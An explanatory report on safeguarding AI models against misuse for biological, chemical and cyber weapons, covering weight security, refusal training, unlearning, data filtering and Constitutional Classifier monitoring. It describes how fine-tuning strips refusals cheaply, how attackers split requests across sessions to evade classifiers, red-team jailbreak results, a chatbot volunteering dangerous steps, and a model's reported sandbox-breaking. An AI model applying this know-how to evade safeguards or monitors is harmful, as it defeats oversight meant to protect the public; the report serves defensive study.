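# Securing AI model weights and preventing unintended elicitation as defences against weapons misuse

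## How AI could help make weapons, and two ways to deny that help

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include much of the open literature on pathogens, toxic chemicals and the weaknesses of computer systems. A model that can help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator may therefore also help someone who wants to build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. A developer can deny that help in two ways: by stopping the model from giving it to users, and by stopping anyone from stealing the model. It is unclear whether ordinary engineering can make either defence strong enough to rely on, or whether one or both need a technical breakthrough.

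### Weights, elicitation and safeguards

A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Whatever the model has learned, from grammar to virology, is spread across the weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, but the file still fits on a few ordinary storage drives. Anyone with the file and enough of the right chips can run the model and also alter it.

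Customers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic never receive the model's weights. They type a question into a website, or their software sends it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. The developer's computers run the question through the weights and return only the answer. The developer can therefore inspect questions and answers, close accounts, and tighten its rules quickly.

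Elicitation means drawing a capability or behaviour out of a model through prompts, further training or added tools. Most of it is innocent. A practised user can often get far more out of a model than a casual one. Unintended elicitation draws out what the developer meant to withhold. A user may do this on purpose with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, but it can also happen when nobody attacks the model. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, said it added dangerous steps he had not asked for, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. The company added safeguards afterwards, but Relman thought them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and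 do not enable real-world harm.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are built into the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of data, so that the model refuses certain requests. Others are separate from the weights, and the most important of these is the classifier, which flags or blocks dangerous exchanges. A classifier can be a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal signals.

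The newest Claude models show how much can depend on this outer layer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations apply through verification programmes for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block probing networks for weaknesses, writing programs that exploit software flaws, and most biology research tasks, and that an older Claude model answers instead. Blocking most biology research tasks suggests that Anthropic cannot yet separate dangerous questions from legitimate ones finely enough to block only the dangerous ones.

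### What help, and for whom

*Public Safety*, a chapter in a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes two risks. A model might help people without expertise to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for instance by serving as a chemistry expert or a laboratory assistant. It might also automate the discovery of software flaws and the attacks that exploit them. At the time, NTIA judged that no model offered more help with CBRN weapons than open sources on the internet did. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with such weapons.

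In biology and chemistry, a chatbot mostly advises. It can gather scattered literature, propose a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed, but a person must still find the materials and do the work. A cyber operation takes place entirely on computers, so a model with the right tools can do part of the work itself. Defenders want a model that can find software vulnerabilities as much as attackers do. In a test by Anthropic that Help Net Security reported, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities. Because these were already public, the score is an imperfect guide to how well the model finds new ones, but an engineer at Mozilla, Firefox's maker, said it had also roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures at the company.

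How much a model helps depends on what its user lacks, and novices, who are numerous, lack nearly everything. Successful biological attacks are very rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this partly to how rarely the motive coincides with deep expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, fears that a powerful model that anyone could pay to use would give malicious people of average ability the expertise.

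A trained scientist already has the practical skills and perhaps the laboratory, so help from AI would mean faster work, a way into a neighbouring speciality, or a design that nobody has made before. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the five cases of possible biological misuse Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists, though the company said it could not assert that they intended harm. A state programme has staff, money and time, and probably gains least from explanations. It may still gain from faster work, and Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

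Not everyone thinks novices are worth worrying about. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that models help substantially with research and planning, but that most of the later steps are still physical and depend on experience. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With seven steps and an even chance at each, that is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%.

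The arithmetic is right, but it also means that modest help at every step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If a model raised the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of finishing would rise from about 0.8% to about 8.2%, a tenfold increase. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on the testable claim that models help with only a few of the steps.

### Uplift on paper

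Researchers disagree about the size of AI's uplift, which is how much better someone does at a dangerous task with the model than without it. In written tests, the uplift is large. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

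Uplift depends on whether a person can get an answer out of a model and use it, so a model's own score is not enough to show it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) measured uplift directly. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had language models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts who had used the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three.

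The models often did even better on their own. On the virology test, the assisted novices scored 28%, about half what the newest models scored without a human. The novices were failing to elicit much of the information the models could provide, so uplift could grow through practice or a better interface even if the models didn't change.

### The laboratory trial

All of that work was done on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic,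 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models before being assigned to a group, and no further teaching after that.

The participants faced five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measuring genetic material. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a poor result cannot be due to classifiers blocking answers.

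The preregistered main outcome was success at all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). No single task showed a significant difference across all participants either. The closest to significance was growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025).

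The more detailed measures lean towards some benefit. Hong and colleagues split the later four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, they pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to considerable help.

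So few participants finished that the trial provided little evidence on its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the study, notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect for these users and models, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

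The advantage on paper may have shrunk so much because laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by watching and doing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which is consistent with this explanation. The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the American research institute RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

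Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so if mistakes were the main obstacle, the 2025 result is already out of date. It should hold up longer if the main obstacle was people's lack of hands-on experience.

The trial cannot settle this for the models of late 2026. Its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than a real project would be. But they gave participants little practice at prompting and none of the specialised biology tools that have appeared since. They also excluded trained scientists, so the trial provides no evidence about that group.

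### The developers' own thresholds

The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Developers release models faster than that, so they decide how much protection a new model needs by comparing its capabilities with thresholds they wrote themselves.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons and depends on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the technical document released with the model in September, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and judged, with some uncertainty, that CB-2 was not. The company had revised the CB-2 threshold shortly before, according to its *Risk Report* (2026) from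 August, so findings from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, did not reach CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the evidence from the model's system card. Teams that included specialists used the model on demanding stand-in projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the estimate was 8.4 days. In the virus project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how novel its ideas were.

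thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it, and that is the right question. An estimate that nearly doubles from one model to the next, with no published number at which it would count as too high, leaves the finding resting on the company's judgement. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, to run larger exercises with people, and to commission independent assessments of the risk.

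OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, in a post titled *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the second tier on Anthropic's cyber scale, which would require a model to run entire operations autonomously and develop new methods of attack. The two companies wrote their scales separately, so the different ratings do not establish that Astra is the more dangerous model.

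### Why each defence depends on the other

Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so a thief who copied it would have both products and no reason to run the classifiers that separate them. The refusals trained into the weights offer little more protection, because further training can remove them. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 13B, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 and without loss of performance. A developer also cannot recall stolen weights, whereas it can respond to a new jailbreak by changing the system that everyone uses.

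Securing the weights does not stop a model from giving dangerous help to anyone who asks. An attacker who can get that help with a paid subscription does not need to steal the weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that over a year the safeguards hold with probability 0.9, the weights stay secure with probability 0.9, and the two are independent. Then both defences hold with probability 0.81, which leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one fails. Perfecting one defence without improving the other would raise that probability only from 0.81 to 0.9. Independence is doubtful, because a company that is careless about one defence may be careless about the other, and an intruder might learn how the classifiers work. But the assumption makes little difference at these values, since the probability that both defences hold must lie between 0.8 and 0.9 however the two failures are related.

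The single figure does not distinguish between attackers. A novice has no realistic way to steal weights from a major company, so safeguards are nearly the whole defence against novices. A capable intelligence service might manage the theft, after which the quality of the safeguards would hardly matter. An attacker needs neither route if somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can prevent people from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends adding barriers outside the model, including screening orders for the materials a weapon would need.

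## Training a model to refuse, and removing dangerous knowledge from it

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the classifiers behind but takes whatever safeguards the developer trained into the weights. How much protection those safeguards give depends largely on when the developer added them. A model gets nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Post-training is much shorter and mainly shapes how the model uses what it already knows. Refusal training, adversarial training and unlearning usually happen in post-training, after the model has learned the dangerous material. Filtering is done before pretraining begins, to remove that material from the training text.

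### Refusals and adversarial training

In refusal training, the developer gives the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply. Developers often add a second round, in which people or other models rate the model's answers and the model is trained to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe refusal training as the industry's main way of reducing misuse in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

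Refusal training changes which requests the model answers but leaves the underlying knowledge mostly unchanged. A jailbreak succeeds by putting a request in a form that the training did not prepare the model to refuse. Someone who can alter the weights does not need a jailbreak, because a few steps of fine-tuning can remove the refusals. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made on a small batch of examples.) The researchers who stripped Llama 2 of its refusals for under $200 exploited the same weakness. An attacker does not always need to steal the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, and Qi and colleagues note that this can remove safeguards too.

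Developers can strengthen a model's refusals by training it to resist attacks that have worked. This adversarial training helps against known jailbreaks and perhaps similar ones, but attackers can keep inventing others. A more general version, latent adversarial training, doesn't need attack prompts. At each training step, a program searches for a disturbance to the model's internal signals that would produce the unwanted answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. One disturbance can stand in for many prompts that nobody has written yet. But the model still holds the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker with the weights can change them in ways the training never simulated. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that each existing method trains against only a narrow class of tampering.

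### Unlearning after training

Unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, that the next layer uses. An unlearning method called RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful questions look like random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

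Another method, TAR, begins with a similar scrambling and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the scrambling will survive real ones. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, 2025) reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues cite a stronger claim, that TAR, tested against 28 attacks, resists up to 5,000 steps.

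Qi and colleagues repeated these tests on the models that the developers had released. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the fine-tuning examples in each of five runs. At two of the learning rates (the size of each adjustment), the most successful attack left the model almost as harmful as the original Llama 2 model with no defence. The published result fell within the range of the five runs, but it came from only one ordering. TAR also failed when the researchers changed only the random seed. An attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result, so a defence that holds only on average offers little protection.

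Tamper resistance is how much further training a safeguard survives when an attacker holds the weights. Qi and colleagues compare evaluating it to rating a safe. The TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools or longer attacks. Claims about tamper resistance need to be similarly narrow.

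Later evidence is no more favourable to these methods. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best post-training safeguards last several hundred training steps when people other than their inventors attack them, and many last only dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an attacker needs only dozens of training examples and a few minutes to remove safeguards.

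### Suppressing a capability or never teaching it

A few dozen examples contain too little information to teach a model virology. If a model can answer a wide range of virology questions after being fine-tuned on them, it must have kept most of the answers. The safeguard had only made them harder to reach, and fine-tuning reverses that small change much faster than it could build the knowledge from nothing.

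O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge or only suppresses it. They applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects the model's representations of harmful text, and then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they used as text unrelated to the suppressed biology. The suppression quickly stopped working. The new text did not teach the biology, so the model must still have had it. Models that had never seen the dangerous biology learned none of it from the same fine-tuning.

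If a model never learned a dangerous capability, an attacker who wants it has to find suitable texts and pay for enough computing to train the model on them. A model without the knowledge is also less likely to give a dangerous step to a user who didn't ask for one.

### How much fine-tuning a filtered model withstood

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered data. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the simpler version of the filter, they removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In the more careful version, they used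 a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the last phase of training, and put these back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers measured the effect of the filtering with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% just by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did not do noticeably worse on tests of general knowledge.

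Then they attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. That is a large improvement on methods that fail within a few hundred steps, but it's not much fine-tuning. All the attacks together took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

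Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run costs about $50 and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood 305 million tokens, so a successful attack could cost more. But they concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little.

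They are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to get the texts. The dataset used in their attack, together with related tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This argument is strongest for unpublished knowledge, but the documents the filter removed came from a public dataset and are still public. It is unknown how good an attacker's texts would have to be.

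O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models false biology by mixing documents containing it into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about biological threats from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, then gave the models each question along with the summary that contained its answer. The filtered models did well. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a user may not have to find the relevant paper themselves.

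O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for a dangerous text could read it without the model's help, which would limit the uplift. This is only partly convincing, because novices with language models in Zhang's experiment were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, so having access to the literature is not the same as being able to use it. But those models had some knowledge of biology, which probably helped them as it helps a human expert who searches the same literature. How much protection filtering gives depends heavily on whether a large model that is ignorant of a field can search its literature as well as one that knows it, and Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this.

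Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the supplied papers, but fine-tuning undid this protection. No defence in the study worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with papers.

### The follow-ups of 2026

Filtering might work better or worse in a larger model, which can learn more from fewer examples. There is little evidence on large language models. Casper and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in which filtering, as implemented, was ineffective, and suggest that much depends on how the filtering is done. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, but that their methods and the methods' effectiveness are not public.

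Two experiments from late 2026 measured how the effort needed to undo a filter changes with model size, although neither used a language model as large as O'Brien's. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models with up to 1.03 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then attacked the filtered model by fine-tuning it on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

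At the largest model size, filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning. Unlearning applied after filtering raised that only to 0.15 million, but filtering with suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. So it matters a lot whether the developer suppresses the knowledge during pretraining or afterwards.

Glarou and Jaggi's filter failed after 0.10 million tokens while O'Brien's withstood 305 million, but the two experiments judged failure by very different standards. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a fairly capable model could answer difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether a small model could predict medical papers as well as another small model. A model can improve at that partly by learning what papers look like, a problem for which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes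 a control in a related experiment. Glarou and Jaggi's figures are therefore a better guide to which method is stronger than to how long any of them would protect real weapons knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as a chatbot learns from text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some already leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at handling them, and the gap between the two versions grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed nearly all of the gap, and the computing for this cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The data cost almost nothing because most of it is public.

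### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking, and what science loses

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Much of what a model would need to know about a dangerous pathogen fits that description, but general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, do not. Two other teams filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

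Skill in cyber attacks is harder to remove, because finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding what the program does, and a model can learn that from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. A developer could remove published descriptions of attacks, but a model that programs well enough might work out many of the techniques again. Removing the code as well would ruin the model's ability to program, and defenders need the same skill to find and repair flaws. This argument is based on reasoning rather than experiments. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between hacking and defensive security as an open question.

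Filtering out dangerous biology can also remove harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of terms to flag documents, which picked out 9.36% of those in the last phase of training. After their classifier reviewed the flagged documents, they removed only 4.96%, so the list had caught nearly as many harmless documents as suspicious ones. They found no loss in school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of that check because those subjects overlap with what they had filtered. Their result is therefore little evidence of how filtering would affect the people who would miss the material most, such as virologists and vaccine researchers.

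Glarou and Jaggi did measure the damage to a neighbouring subject. Filtering out medicine raised their largest model's error by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, on the same scale. With suppression added, the increases were 4.09 and 0.59. Adding suppression did more damage in both subjects but concentrated it much more in medicine.

A company that keeps its weights private can make up for some of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers, but only for trusted users. Legitimate scientists could then go on working because the model can use facts supplied to it that it never learned, although attackers can exploit the same ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a method that sorts the training texts by subject and directs what the model learns from four sensitive fields, including virology,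 into separate modules. In its experiments, the models had about 800 million weights and each module had 49.2 million. A developer can leave a module out of the public version and keep it for approved users.

### What would survive a theft

A thief who wanted to use a stolen model for weapons work could remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars at most, if Llama 2 is a guide. Adversarial training and unlearning would probably be only slightly harder to undo. Filtering the training data would work until the thief fine-tuned the model on the missing material or gave it the relevant papers. Filtering also protects only a model that never learned the material, so if a company keeps an unfiltered model for approved customers, or stores the sensitive modules next to the rest, a thief can take those instead.

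The breakthrough that researchers would like is a safeguard that costs as much to remove as the capability cost to train. An attacker would then gain nothing by starting from the stolen model. For comparison, these are the amounts of fine-tuning in the experiments above, as a share of the tokens each model saw in training:

| Experiment | Largest model | Fine-tuning | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
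| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion weights | 305 million tokens, withstood | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens, undone | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens, undone | 0.010% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion (proteins) | up to 1.4 billion tokens, undone | about 0.4% |

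Comparing an attacker's training with all of the developer's slightly overstates the gap, since a developer spends only part of training on any one subject. A model that knew no virology would still need less training to learn it than a blank model would, because it already knows English and chemistry. But a gap remains after allowing for this. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training text, roughly 4 billion tokens, and by their measure an attacker could make up for the loss with about a two-thousandth of that amount.

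It is also unclear whether the gap shrinks as models grow. For the protein models, the share of training needed to undo the filter rose with size. Undoing Glarou and Jaggi's best method took more tokens in larger models, from 0.39 million in the smallest to 2.09 million in the largest, but the larger models had also trained on more text, so the share of training fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting on the largest model, which may explain some of the fall. Still, a method's advantage over plain filtering can grow without the method getting closer to the goal.

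Nobody has shown that these shares would carry over to a model that cost $100 million to train. If they did, undoing the safeguard would cost about $10,000 at 0.010% and $400,000 at 0.4%. Either sum might stop an amateur, but neither would stop a state capable of stealing the weights. Such a state would also have scientists who could choose the texts.

An amateur may not need to restore a model's missing knowledge themselves. If stolen weights became public, one competent person could restore it and post the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of open-weight models altered to disable their safeguards.

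## Classifiers and monitoring around the model, and how they have held

A company that keeps its weights private doesn't have to rely only on the model's training to prevent misuse. It can also put checks between the customer and the model, and keep checking after the model has answered. These checks have improved a great deal since 2025 at the companies that have worked hardest on them, but skilled testers can still get past some of them within hours.

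### One request through the layers

If a user asks Claude for help making a virus spread more easily, Anthropic first checks the user's account. It does not offer its service in some countries and blocks connections from them, and the account determines which model the user can reach and how strict that model's safeguards are. These checks work only if the account belongs to the person using it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse it found on its own service, describes an extortion group that used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

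Next, a classifier screens the question and can block a plain request for weapons help before it reaches the model. Developers differ in what they look for at this stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks only whether content is about biology, and one that uses more compute then examines the biology content.

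If the question passes, the model starts to answer, and two kinds of detector run as it writes. One reads the model's internal signals, and the other reads the question together with the answer so far. Chatbots display their answers as they produce them, so the detectors have to work before the answer is complete. When a score gets too high, the system cuts the answer off, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

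Other checks happen after the conversation. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, threat intelligence, rapid response and a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks) alongside its real-time classifiers. Reviewers can connect conversations that look harmless individually, a pattern that a classifier reading one exchange at a time will often miss. When an Iranian group used Claude to build surveillance software, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards held less consistently once the group split the work into small pieces across many sessions.

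Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban cannot undo what the user has already learned. Reviewers also need records, and some services run under zero data retention, meaning the provider stores none of the conversations.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic switched on protections aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main one was a system called Constitutional Classifiers. Its constitution is a written set of rules about what the model may and may not help with in a subject. Anthropic's researchers use a language model to turn the rules into many example conversations, then train the classifiers on these examples.

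The 2025 system used one classifier to check questions and another to check answers. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it awkward to use widely. By design, the answer classifier also had no access to the questions, so it could miss answers that look harmless on their own but are dangerous in reply to a particular question.

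Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited this. The techniques that fooled the classifiers also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less, and more recent research suggests that the reduction disappears as models become more capable.

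The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the question and repeats the check as the answer grows. It made the system more robust but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce that cost, the researchers arranged the checks in a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. In this version, about 10% of the traffic went to the larger classifier.

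Most of the remaining cost was in the small classifier, so they replaced it with a probe, a detector that reuses the numbers the model computes anyway. A linear probe multiplies each internal signal by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · x + b

x is the list of signals at one token, w is the list of learned weights, and b is a constant. A standard function turns z into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

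A probe that works in the middle of an answer has to give a verdict at every token, but its training examples carry only one label for the whole exchange. Because harmful and harmless exchanges can begin in exactly the same way, ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that shared beginning as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues averaged z over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the error at each position in proportion to exp(z), using the averaged z, so that training concentrated on the passages the probe scored as most harmful. As a result, the innocent beginning of a harmful exchange has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

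In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then adds their scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This combination caught more attacks than a pair of text classifiers, apparently because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch attacks that the other misses.

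### How much the red-teaming shows

Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, tried to break each version for bounties. They looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. The researchers called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions.

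| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attempts | Worked on more than five questions | Worked on all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

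If the first version of the checks still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the last would add less than 1%, which leaves a company little excuse for omitting them.

The gain in robustness is harder to judge. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the first version's failure rate, that many attempts would find about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, they would find 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but the same people make thousands of related attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The final system is probably more robust than the 2025 design. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the cascade needs, but there is no good evidence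 that it also made the cascade more robust.

Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that works on all eight questions. But earlier in the paper they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and the red-teamers did find one that meets that definition. Six answers out of eight might still be very useful to someone planning an attack.

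Bounty hunters' failure to break a safeguard is also weak evidence that stronger attackers would fail. Participants in the bounty programme found no method that worked on all eight questions against the version of the cascade that had no probe. Experts outside the programme found one, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. That rate is slightly higher than for the cascade without the probe. Comparing it with the original system's 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

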